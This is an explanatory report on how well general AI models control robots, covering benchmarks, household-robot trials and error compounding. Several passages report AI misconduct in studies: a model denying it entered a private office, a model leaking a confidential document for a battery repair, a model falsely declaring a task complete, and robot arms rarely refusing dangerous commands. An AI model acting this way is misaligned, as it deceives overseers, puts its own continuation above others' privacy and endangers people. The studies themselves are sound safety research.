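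Hands with several fingers make contact harder to control. In the Galbot team's tests, when Astra controlled such hands without a VLA, closing all the fingers at once sometimes pushed the object away. Touch sensors can help. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra could use the sensor readings to correct its movements.

### Delay

The Galbot team also had Astra control a simulated robot's walking. A 30-second run took 250 calls to the model, which averaged 39.86 seconds each, or about two hours and 46 minutes in total. The simulation paused during every call. A real robot would have had to balance in mid-stride each time, and would probably have fallen. Each call covered only 0.12 seconds of movement, so Astra would have to respond more than 300 times faster to control the walk in real time this way. Even with the pauses, the robot did not reach the goal in any of its five attempts at an obstacle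 course.

VLAs are fast partly because they are small. According to Understanding Robots, Physical Intelligence's first VLA, π0, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. The largest version of RT-2 could issue only one to three commands a second. Understanding Robots estimates that Astra has trillions of parameters. A model that large can't run on board a robot, so the robot would also need a smaller model in case it lost its internet connection.

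How much a delay matters depends on the task. A gripper above a mug can usually wait 40 seconds, but a robot that is carrying a tray or pouring water can't. Designers can therefore leave the parts that need fast responses to other software. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026) found that Astra, though slow, could direct a humanoid robot's manipulation while a fast controller handled locomotion.

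### What general models can do without robot training

General models were still poor at controlling robots directly in July 2026. Understanding Robots reports that the best of them in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time on LIBERO, a set of tasks for a robot arm, compared with 86% for a VLA called MolmoAct. Astra, released in September, put a block into a bowl 95% of the time in a test by Robocurve, an independent robotics evaluator. Claude Fable 5 had succeeded 5% of the time on the same task.

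The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Anthropic as attributing its models' progress in robotics to general scaling rather than a concerted effort. However, "without robot-specific training" means only that the testers gave a model no such training. Its developer may have trained it on material about robots.

The Galbot team's results allow a comparison of the three designs.

| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra directing π0.5 | Astra alone |
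|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten two-armed tasks (success) | 16% | 48% | 26% |
| RoboLab, ten one-armed tasks (success) | 36% | 92% | 98% |
| Ten tasks with multi-fingered hands (score out of 100) | 44.2 | 61.6 | 16.6 |

The combination did best on RoboDojo and on the tasks with multi-fingered hands, where the version of π0.5 that Astra directed had trained on the tasks. RoboLab provides no training data, so π0.5 was less useful there, and Astra did slightly better without it. The 16% comes from published results that the team reweighted to match its choice of tasks, which favoured tasks that were hard for π0.5. The 98% may also depend on the choice of tasks, because the Joint Research Team describes Astra's success on RoboLab as only moderate.

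Individual RoboDojo tasks show where Astra's strength lies. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

| Task | π0.5 alone | Astra directing π0.5 | Astra alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange number tiles to form the largest number | 2 | 50 | 57 |
| Sort objects according to a verbal instruction | 1 | 38 | 60 |
| Sort objects by type | 25 | 71 | 100 |
| Fold clothes | 29 | 100 | 40 |
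| Put bottles in a bin | 80 | 100 | 36 |
| Build a tower | 38 | 64 | 12 |

Astra did best alone on the three tasks that depend mainly on knowing where things should go. It did much worse on towers and bottles, which are difficult to handle. Understanding Robots found the same pattern in the full set of 42 tasks. Astra briefly led the RoboDojo leaderboard, but a specialized model might have ranked first if the benchmark had included a couple more precision tasks.

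Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark to isolate this weakness. Its tasks are easy to understand but require exact alignment, combined turning and sliding, and some ability to predict what the arm will hit. Astra succeeded on 11.1% of attempts. On real robots, it reliably picked up and placed simple objects but had an overall success rate of only 40%, and it sometimes chose unsafe grips.

The Joint Research Team obtained a far higher score on RoboDojo, 81.9%, by letting Astra study demonstrations of each task before the test and take up to ten times the standard number of steps. Astra wrote notes and programs for later use as it studied. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate because it often noticed a failed grasp and tried again. This is good evidence that Astra can correct its own mistakes, but the method works less well outside a simulator, because demonstrations for a new task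 are expensive to collect on a real robot and some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be fixed by trying again.

### Comparison with a human operator

Unlike these scores, the Physical AI Leaderboard (PhAIL) compares a robot's pace with a person's. The robotics company Positronic runs the leaderboard, which tests VLAs on a real arm. Its partner Nebius describes the task as moving items from bin to bin, as in a warehouse that fills orders. For the human baseline, a person remotely operates the same arm and gripper, so the hardware alone can't explain a VLA's shortfall.

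PhAIL combines reliability and speed into throughput, the number of successful picks in a given time. For example, a VLA that succeeds in 90% of its attempts and takes 40 seconds for each completes about 81 picks an hour. A person who never fails and takes eight seconds per pick completes 450, so the VLA has only 18% of the person's throughput.

In April 2026, the best of four open VLAs reached 5% of human throughput, according to Positronic's slides for *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026). At that rate, a robot would need 20 hours to do an hour of human work. A person also had to help it about every four minutes. These results predate Astra and cover only one kind of task, so they are a baseline for later progress rather than a measure of today's best robots.

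The slides also warn that ten runs prove nothing, and that warning applies to much of the evidence on robots. Astra and π0.5 together scored 48% on RoboDojo, but even with 50 attempts, that result has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Household and workplace jobs in simulation

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes AA-Robotics-Sim, a benchmark from November 2026 in which general models control a whole simulated humanoid. The robot is a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, and the models move it by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

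GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71.0 points out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the original GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1, so OpenAI's flagship gained about 25 points in less than three months. The score includes partial credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. It succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: walking to a goal without moving any packages, playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. In the other six tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes.

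In one of those tasks, nine models had ten episodes each to put a single dish into a dishwasher rack, and the dish ended up in the rack in only five of the 90 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. According to Laurente-Ticong, grasping was a persistent problem. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it had pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had the information that it was fragile.

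All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time, but a separate controller kept it balanced. This result is consistent with Astra's failure on the Galbot team's obstacle course, where it had to plan the body's motion in far more detail. For the dishes, the models had no comparable controller for grasping.

Longer jobs are even harder. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese press report, describes the first results of Robots' Last Exam, released on 28 November 2026. The exam draws its tasks from a US government classification of occupations and sets them in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. A workflow might require the robot to fetch the right utensils, operate a machine and serve a drink, so an early mistake can make the remaining steps impossible. None of nine models completed any of the 16 workflows with a simulated Astribot S1,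 a two-armed robot.

When the models instead used free-floating grippers and a camera they could move anywhere, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. The robot's body therefore accounts for part of the difficulty, because floating grippers have no elbows that can hit a shelf and no limit on their reach. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the body's effect, since the movable camera also gave the models a better view. Even without a body, the best model failed 11 of the 16 workflows. Fable 5.2 did better on short, separate tasks with a prepared starting position, completing 46 of 80.

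*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) reports a similar failure on its RoboWorld benchmark, where three leading models completed none of the 25 test tasks. At least one model succeeded on 44% of 25 easier tasks. Success fell as robots could make more independent movements. Using robot arms fixed in place, the models completed 18% to 35% of the easier tasks.

### Why the robots fail

Some of the failures come from the software between the model and the robot. Robocurve found that better control tools raised GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate from 66% to 97% on six easy tasks. Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve comparison in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, it had to wait for another model response between commands. The new tools let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once.

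| | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average model cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Both conditions used the same model and call limit. Ten attempts is a small sample, but if the controls had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1.6% chance of all five failures falling in the original group. Taking four minutes for three bottles is still slow.

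In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) separated the causes further. They started with the standard harness in which Astra controls two simulated arms on RoboDojo, then added changes one at a time and kept those that helped enough to justify their cost.

| Added change | Score | Full success | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard harness) | 29.7 | 22.5% | Not given |
| Keep all images from the attempt | 34.7 | 27.1% | $3.76 |
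| Stop each movement after 0.8 seconds | 38.0 | 31.0% | $4.94 |
| Report readings from the robot's grippers | 39.8 | 33.3% | $5.51 |
| Estimate the distance to objects | 42.4 | 35.4% | $7.74 |
| Calculate 3D positions with code, with no limit on decisions | 50.3 | 43.3% | $12.53 |

The standard harness discarded all but the most recent images, so Astra could no longer see where an object had been before the arm hid it. It also let each movement finish before Astra could look again. Occasionally the planning software produced a wild motion that swept an arm across the table. Stopping each movement after 0.8 seconds gave Astra a chance to correct such motions, though it didn't prevent them. These two changes to the harness removed much of Astra's apparent clumsiness and brought its score on precision tasks close to that of the strongest VLA on the leaderboard at the time.

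Perception was another limit. With distance images, a gripper closed on nothing 16 times over 42 attempts, down from 41, even when a second model estimated the distances from ordinary pictures and was wrong by tens of centimetres. Such estimates may help because they can still show which of two objects is closer. Exact distances from the simulator raised the score to 46.0, compared with 42.4 for the estimates. VLAs also depend on a clear view. In Positronic's April tests, a VLA called GR00T did 22 percentage points worse when a camera was blocked.

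A robot also has to see whether it has succeeded. In one of the Galbot team's tests, Astra had to stand an egg upright and declared the task complete while the egg was lying on its side. Testers can measure the effect of perception more directly by also giving an agent the simulator's record of where everything is. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), which covers 47 robots, separates what an agent can do with that record from what it can do through the robot's sensors.

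More reasoning time didn't fix these problems. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Astra scored 33.3 at low reasoning effort, 38.0 at medium and 37.4 at high. Some mistakes were still failures of reasoning in a broad sense, such as plans that didn't suit the arm's shape. The Joint Research Team saw Astra concentrate on its current step and leave a refrigerator open. Longer thinking may not help if the model knows too little about how arms and objects behave.

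A hardware failure can end an attempt whatever the model decides. In 25 of 300 Robocurve trials, a $2,999 robot arm overheated and ended the attempt, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. Excluding those 25 trials raised Astra's completion rate only from 61.9% to 64.5%, so overheating explained few of its failures.

A general model can succeed at a task and still be slow. Understanding Robots reports that when Robocurve covered a bowl with paper and asked for a block inside it, Claude Opus 5 worked out that it had to remove the paper. It took seven minutes, while a specialized model needed about seven seconds. Most simulators hide this delay by waiting for the model. The Joint Research Team built a prototype test in which the world keeps changing while Astra thinks, and found that Astra's observations could be out of date before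 the robot moved.

A slow model can also train a fast one. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, a leading model wrote programs that controlled simulated robots, using information from the simulator that a real robot wouldn't have. The recorded movements then served as demonstrations for π0.5, a VLA that received only camera images and the robot's joint readings. The large model does its reasoning before the robot starts work, and the VLA controls the movements.

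## Household robots in unfamiliar homes and unexpected situations

A robot that has learned to pick up a mug in one kitchen must also be able to do it in other kitchens, where the mugs, lighting and worktop height are different. Most robots that work reliably today don't face this problem because their surroundings hardly change.

### Why a home is harder than a warehouse

Companies can change a factory or warehouse to suit a robot. In 2025, BMW tested Figure 02, a humanoid robot from the Californian company Figure, for ten months at a plant in South Carolina. The robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. According to BMW's account, the pilot also involved extra safety barriers, partitions and better 5G coverage.

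*Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), describes a similar arrangement at Amazon. The company's Vulcan robot, a fixed arm that picks and stows goods, works in an area that people don't enter and calls for human help with the rare item it can't handle. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

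Living rooms are not designed for robots. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* explains that objects lie in unpredictable places, furniture leaves only narrow paths, and soft things such as towels and pillows move and change shape as the robot handles them. Many actions take both hands, and sometimes the robot has to free one partway through. Appliance doors and buttons differ from home to home. People and pets also move around, so a child may grab the toy that the robot was reaching for.

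A robot that copes with new rooms may still not cope with a familiar object in an unusual state. Rivière and Denain found no tests of whether a kitchen robot could handle dried food as well as fresh food, or a nearly full dishwasher as well as a nearly empty one. They also explain that robots cross rooms more reliably than they handle objects because crossing a room requires less precision. A robot can be ten centimetres off course on its way to the kitchen without harm, but not when it reaches for a glass.

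Speed matters less in homes. Robots took two to ten times as long as people to do the household tasks in the assessment, but a robot that needs half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner time if she can leave it unattended.

### Epoch AI's assessment of six chores

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded robots on six chores, using the best evidence they could find for any robot. "Validated in lab" means robots have shown most of the necessary abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled surroundings. "Significant limits" means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and "early research" means they have shown only fragments of the task. No chore reached either of the two higher grades, which are for pilot projects and established commercial use.

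| Chore | Grade | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success, and harder items such as jeans with 75% | Commercial use with the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put things away and made beds in new homes | Reliable success on the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Loaded dishwashers and wiped surfaces, in separate demonstrations | One robot that does the whole job |
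| Water plants | Significant limits | Poured from a watering can, with spills on leaves and floor | New plants and new places |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | Carried a bag out of a building, or dropped one into an outdoor bin | Taking the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Grilled meat, made a sandwich, made an omelette | A pasta dish or salad, and learning new recipes from a few demonstrations |

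Laundry and tidying were the only chores that robots had clearly shown they could do in new homes and with new objects. Rivière and Denain consider this kind of transfer the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations show a robot that its makers have fine-tuned for one task in one setting. They advise readers not to assume transfer unless a demonstration explicitly shows it.

Folding laundry can be much easier for a robot in a business than in a home. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed a quality check. Those towels were simple and uniform, whereas a household robot has to fold whatever comes out of the dryer. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large consumer market, even at around $20,000.

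Since February, household robots have improved most clearly at the two chores they already did best. By then, Figure had shown its robot tidying a sofa area, but the setting appeared to be controlled and there was no sign that the robot could do the same elsewhere. In September, the company reported results from 30 unfamiliar homes. Kitchen work has improved less visibly. In November, general models still rarely got a dish into the rack in AA-Robotics-Sim's simulated kitchens.

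### How small errors add up

Household jobs have many steps, so a small chance of error at each step adds up, as it does in a long Tower of Hanoi solution. If a job has 20 steps, each succeeds independently 97% of the time, and one failure ruins the job, the robot will finish about 54% of its jobs (0.97²⁰).

To finish 95% of jobs, the robot would need to succeed at about 99.7% of steps, failing about one in 390 instead of one in 33.

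This calculation assumes that the robot never gets a second chance. Suppose instead that it can retry each step once. Let *p* be the probability that a step succeeds on the first try, and *c* the probability that the robot notices a failed step and can still undo the damage. If the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, the chance of getting through a step becomes

p′ = p + (1 − p) · c · p.

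| Failures that the robot notices and can undo (*c*) | Chance of finishing 20 steps at 97% each |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Half | 73% |
| 90% | 93% |
| All | 98% |

A robot that catches nine out of ten of its mistakes therefore finishes 93% of jobs, even if its first attempts are no better than before. Checking its own work helps it about as much as a much better grip would.

But *c* depends on the chore. It is close to one for a dropped sock and zero for a dropped glass. It is also low for much of cooking, because timing constraints make errors unrecoverable, as Rivière and Denain note. Retries are also less independent than the formula assumes, because the cause of the first failure, such as a wet handle, may still be present on the second try. The robot then has to find another approach, which the agents in the altered computer terminals often failed to do even when they recognized a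 problem.

### Figure's trial in 30 homes

In September, Figure tested its Figure 03 humanoid in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot ran Helix 2.5, a neural network that controls its whole body. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the trial's rules, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese report, gives the result for each chore.

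| Chore | Requirement for success | Time limit | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Fold towels | Four towels folded, with corners within an inch of each other, and put in a basket | Three minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | One minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) |
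| Total | | | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure set these criteria in advance and gave no partial credit. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. For each chore, the company used the same version of the model in all 30 homes, and the robot succeeded at least once in every home.

Figure calls the trial zero-shot because the homes, toys, towels and bedding were all new to the robot. But as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* points out, Figure had already trained the model for each of the three chores with data from other places. The trial therefore tested whether the robot could do a known chore in a new home, which is a more modest ability than working out a new chore from an instruction.

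Tidying may have scored lowest of the three tasks only because it involved more objects. If success with each object was independent of success with the others, finishing 40% of the living rooms would correspond to a success rate of about 94% per toy, while finishing 62% of the towel trials would correspond to only about 89% per towel. Toys may therefore have been easier for the robot than towels.

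#### The effect of pretraining on human behaviour

Before training Helix 2.5 on the chores, Figure trained it on Index, the company's own dataset of human behaviour. According to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, people record everyday activities for Index with a smartphone app and wearable cameras, and the dataset grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. Figure's *Introducing Index* explains that the company first tried to buy such data, but vendors couldn't supply enough of the necessary quality and diversity.

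To measure the effect, Figure trained a second model from random weights, without Index. Both models had the same architecture and chore training, and went through the same blind evaluation. The model without Index succeeded in about 9% of trials (Леви gives 8.3%), compared with 56% for Helix 2.5. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison shows that Index is much better than no pretraining. It doesn't show that Index is better than the usual alternative, which is to start from a vision-language model already trained on images and text, as the previous model, Helix 02, did. A third model built that way would have been a stronger baseline than one with random weights.

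Index may also contain many hours of people doing these same chores. No evaluated task made up more than 1.90% of it, but 35 minutes of video are recorded every second, so even 1% of a single day's recordings is about 500 hours.

Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount. With each doubling, the models made smaller errors in predicting movements in data they hadn't trained on. Figure used the smaller runs to predict the largest run's error almost exactly, and calls this a scaling law for transfer from humans to humanoids. If success in homes rises as predictably, more data could fix many of the failures. However, the law only covers prediction error, and a small drop in that error could lead to many more finished beds or hardly any.

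#### Does 56% count as generalization?

极客公园 reports that two competitors criticized the result. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, said that useful work requires both generalization and reliability, and pointed out that Figure's robot fails nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid robots, said the numbers are evidence that imitation learning doesn't generalize at all. He defines generalization as working every time in a new place.

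Ensslen's definition combines difficulty with unfamiliar homes and general unreliability, which are better kept apart. A robot might fail at 44% of its chores because the homes are unfamiliar, or because it would fail that often anywhere. Figure's own data favour the second explanation. The company compared Helix 2.5 with an older Helix 02 model that had trained for one of the chores in the same place where it was tested. According to Infobae, Helix 2.5 matched that model's success rate in homes it had never entered, with half as much training data for the chore. A better test would be to train Helix 2.5 itself in one of the 30 homes and measure how much it improved there.

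Zhao's objection is harder to answer. His company's ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. 极客公园 warns against comparing this directly with Figure's result, because each of Figure's trials required four towels. But at 99.1% per item, a robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, so the four-towel requirement doesn't explain the difference from Figure's 62%, though differences in the robots, fabrics and surroundings might.

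#### What Figure did not test

The results are Figure's own, and Gulf News notes that they have had no independent peer review. Gulf News also lists what a robot in daily use would have to handle safely, including children, pets, stairs, fragile items and hot appliances. None of the three chores requires the robot to operate an appliance. Toys, towels and bedding also rarely break, so the robot could usually try again, whereas a first mistake with a wine glass might have ended the trial. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video of one retry, in which the robot missed the last object on the floor and then grasped it from another angle.

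The homes may also have been easier than most. The reporter from 极客公园 thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. Figure chose the chores and supplied the objects, so the trial provides little evidence of what happens when a robot finds something on the bed that doesn't belong there.

### Other tests of household robots

Physical Intelligence had tested its π0.5 model in new homes more than a year earlier. According to Rivière and Denain, the company trained it on data from about 104 homes, and it performed almost as well in unfamiliar homes as a version trained in those homes. Figure's trial did not include this comparison. The result suggests that sufficiently varied training lets a robot work in a new home with little loss of performance. π0.5 still often failed on its first try, but probably not mainly because the homes were unfamiliar.

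Physical Intelligence also removed parts of the training data to see which mattered. On tasks close to the training data, the full model followed instructions 86% of the time. Without data from stationary robots in many other homes, the rate fell to 66%, and without an earlier collection of data from other kinds of robots, it fell to 74%. Removing images and text from the web made no difference on this measure. A mobile robot could therefore learn from machines that couldn't move around, just as Figure's humanoid learned from recordings of people. This was useful because the company had only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots.

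Three chores are a small part of housework, and results on a broader range are lower. BEHAVIOR-1K is a benchmark built around 1,000 everyday activities in simulated homes. The best result on it is 12.4%, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual review of the field. That result isn't directly comparable with Figure's 56%, because the robots and tasks differ.

### Delivering butter without arms

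All these tests combine deciding what to do with physically doing it. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure only the decisions. They used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. Its built-in software could map rooms, plan paths and avoid obstacles. A general model chose actions such as driving to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending a message. The overall task was to deliver butter to someone in the building.

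The researchers divided this job into five tasks and also tested the whole delivery. Each model attempted each task five times. Three people did the same tasks by controlling the robot through a web page, using the same tools as the models and without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance. The table shows the three best of the six models.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
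|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Identify the bag that probably holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of up to four metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
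| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Every model failed every attempt at the task with the missing user. The map showed where the user should have been, and the robot had to notice that nobody was there and ask where the user was. No error message appeared, so this resembles the silent failures in the altered terminals. The models also moved on too quickly. In one run, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it.

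Some individual scores are misleading. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% on route planning to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line toward the target, regardless of walls, and repeated failures sometimes let the robot drift around the corner. Claude's zero on the butter bag may be too harsh. In one attempt it tentatively identified the right bag, tried to get a better view and lost track of where it was. An owner would usually want a robot to look more closely before answering.

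Training for robot work didn't obviously help. Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google fine-tuned to reason about physical surroundings, averaged 27%, less than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two may have been built from different starting models, so this is only weak evidence that such training doesn't help.

With five attempts per task, one more success raises a task's score by 20 percentage points. The models all date from 2025, and general models have since become far better at controlling robot arms, so we can't tell from the scores how well the strongest current ones would do. The human result still shows that the robot's camera, map and controls were good enough for the job.

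### Good answers in text, bad decisions in a room

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models on six everyday scenarios. When the researchers described a scenario in text, the models nearly always responded helpfully, honestly and harmlessly. But when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation, the models often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse.

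Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

These two results point to different problems. A model that doesn't realize it is handing a knife to a toddler may have good values but poor perception, so a clearer view of the room could prevent the mistake. A clearer view might also have kept Fable 5.1 out of the office, but poor perception doesn't explain the denial, because the model at least suspected what it had done. If its text answers were honest in the same scenario, then its honesty didn't fully carry over to the robot.

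Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the numbers don't measure how often a real robot would do these things. The study also covers only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic researchers helped write it. It does support a warning that a model can pass safety tests in text and still be unsafe in a kitchen.

In Robocurve's RoboHarm benchmark, three AI systems controlling real robot arms received deliberately dangerous instructions in 300 trials. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the systems explicitly refused on safety grounds only 22 times, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The count alone doesn't show whether the systems failed to recognize the hazards or recognized them and went ahead.

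### Perception, dexterity and judgment

When a robot breaks a glass while loading the dishwasher, the remedy depends on the cause. The robot may have mistaken the glass for plastic, a failure of perception that calls for a better camera or vision model. It may have recognized the glass but squeezed it too hard because it couldn't control its fingers precisely enough, in which case it needs more practice with fragile objects. Or it may have seen and handled the glass correctly but then put a heavy pan on top of it, a failure of judgment that calls for better planning.

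Testers can separate these causes by taking over part of the robot's work. If the model makes the right decision when given a written description of the kitchen, its judgment is probably sound and its perception is at fault. If a person operating the same hands and seeing through the same cameras also breaks the glass, the hardware or the controls are probably to blame. The 56% from Figure's trial doesn't distinguish between the causes, because the robot may have failed to see a toy left on the floor or may have dropped it.

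An experiment from Butter-Bench shows why it can be hard to tell bad judgment from a failure to understand an image. The researchers led Claude Opus 4.1 to believe that its battery was running low and its charger was broken, then offered a repair in exchange for information from a colleague's desk. Claude sent a photo of an open laptop showing a document clearly marked as confidential, but its message described the screen as an email inbox, so it may not have understood what it was sharing.

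The other incident involved stairs. Models sometimes steered the robot toward them as if it could walk down, and stopped after the researchers told them that it had wheels. Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody could list every such limitation for a more complex robot. One model sensibly tried to warn people about the stairs, but it drove the robot closer to take a picture, misjudged its small movements and sent it over the edge.

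A remote human operator can supply perception and judgment that the robot lacks. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home robot priced at $20,000 or $499 a month by subscription. According to Market Business News, 1X says that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely when a task is unfamiliar or complicated. The operator is still limited by NEO's hands and may see private areas of the home. A completed chore is also weaker evidence of the robot's own abilities if a person helped, so buyers would need to know how often operators step in.

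Such plans warrant some caution. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recall that South Korea's information minister predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Human help is still a reasonable way to make an imperfect robot useful, and Amazon's Vulcan already requests it when it can't handle an item. A robot in a home gets fewer clear signals that it needs help. An owner can book an expert for the first time NEO cleans the oven, but not for an unexpected problem such as a chair blocking the dishwasher. The robot then has to notice the problem itself and ask for help, which the models in Butter-Bench failed to do when the user had moved.

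## What further progress toward AGI would require

A home robot that could notice a blocked dishwasher door and deal with it by itself would need abilities that current systems only partly have. Some researchers expect current training methods to produce the rest, given more computing power and more varied practice. Others, most prominently Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, think a different kind of model is needed. AI systems might also find what is missing by doing the research themselves.

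### More compute and more varied practice

The case for present methods starts with their results so far. Between March and September 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 in the minimal harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7%. Singh and colleagues more than doubled a small model's success rate in altered terminals by altering half of its training environments. If reinforcement learning makes a model reliable at whatever it practises, developers should have it practise adapting.

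*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument by treating an environment as a set of rules that determine which actions are possible, what each action does, what the agent can observe and what feedback it gets. Developers can give a household robot more recordings of the same dishwasher being loaded, or more goals, such as unloading it or washing only the glasses, without changing these rules. Giving it a dishwasher whose door slides sideways does change them. Zhang and colleagues argue that only variety in the rules trains an agent to work out new ones when its old strategy fails.

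They also explain why practice in one environment isn't a substitute. Let V(E) be the agent's average performance in environment E after it has had some time to adapt. Ordinary training maximizes V(E₀) for a single environment E₀, whereas they want to maximize the average of V(E) over many environments. To measure how much the agent depends on its surroundings, they use the average of

|V(E) − V(E₀)|.

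Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks in the environment where it trained, 90% in an easier one and 50% in a harder one. The differences of +20 and −20 percentage points average to zero, but their average size is 20 points.

Developers can write programs that generate environments, which makes the rules exact and easy to check. They can also train a model to generate environments from a description, which gives more variety but less control. Either way, the agent's attempts produce new training data. This matters because developers could run out of new, good-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*.

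Zhang and colleagues' paper is a position paper, so the evidence has to come mainly from other people's experiments. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a virtual computer with little more than a command line and a file editor, and tested them on non-programming problems. Without extra training, GPT-5's mathematics score rose from 87.8% to 97.9%, but its biomedicine score fell from 55.8% to 49.0%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, mostly did worse with the computer. Its mathematics score fell from 46.0% to 32.5%, and it tended to move around the system without doing anything useful.

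Cheng and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on general reading tasks. One version received the documents in its prompt and had no computer. The other had to find them among the files on the virtual computer. The table shows how each version scored when tested with the computer.

| Subject | Before training | Trained without the computer | Trained with the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
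| Mathematics | 32.5 | 33.1 | 53.3 |
| Physics | 25.6 | 26.0 | 30.3 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 | 50.4 | 63.3 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Long documents | 10.5 | 14.1 | 17.6 |
| Following instructions | 29.0 | 34.0 | 38.7 |

The reading tasks contained no material aimed at these tests, so the model had evidently learned something general about using a computer. It also needed an average of seven turns, down from almost 24. When tested without a computer, it still improved in mathematics, from 46.0% to 51.0%. A larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, gained much less. It improved by 12 points on long documents but got slightly worse in biomedicine and in following instructions.

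This is good evidence that practice in one environment can help with unfamiliar subjects. It is weaker evidence for what Zhang and colleagues propose, because the virtual computer worked the same way in training and testing even though the subjects changed. If anything, the result supports an alternative view they discuss, that more varied goals in one stable environment bring most of the practical benefit. They largely agree with that view for agents that will only ever work in that environment.

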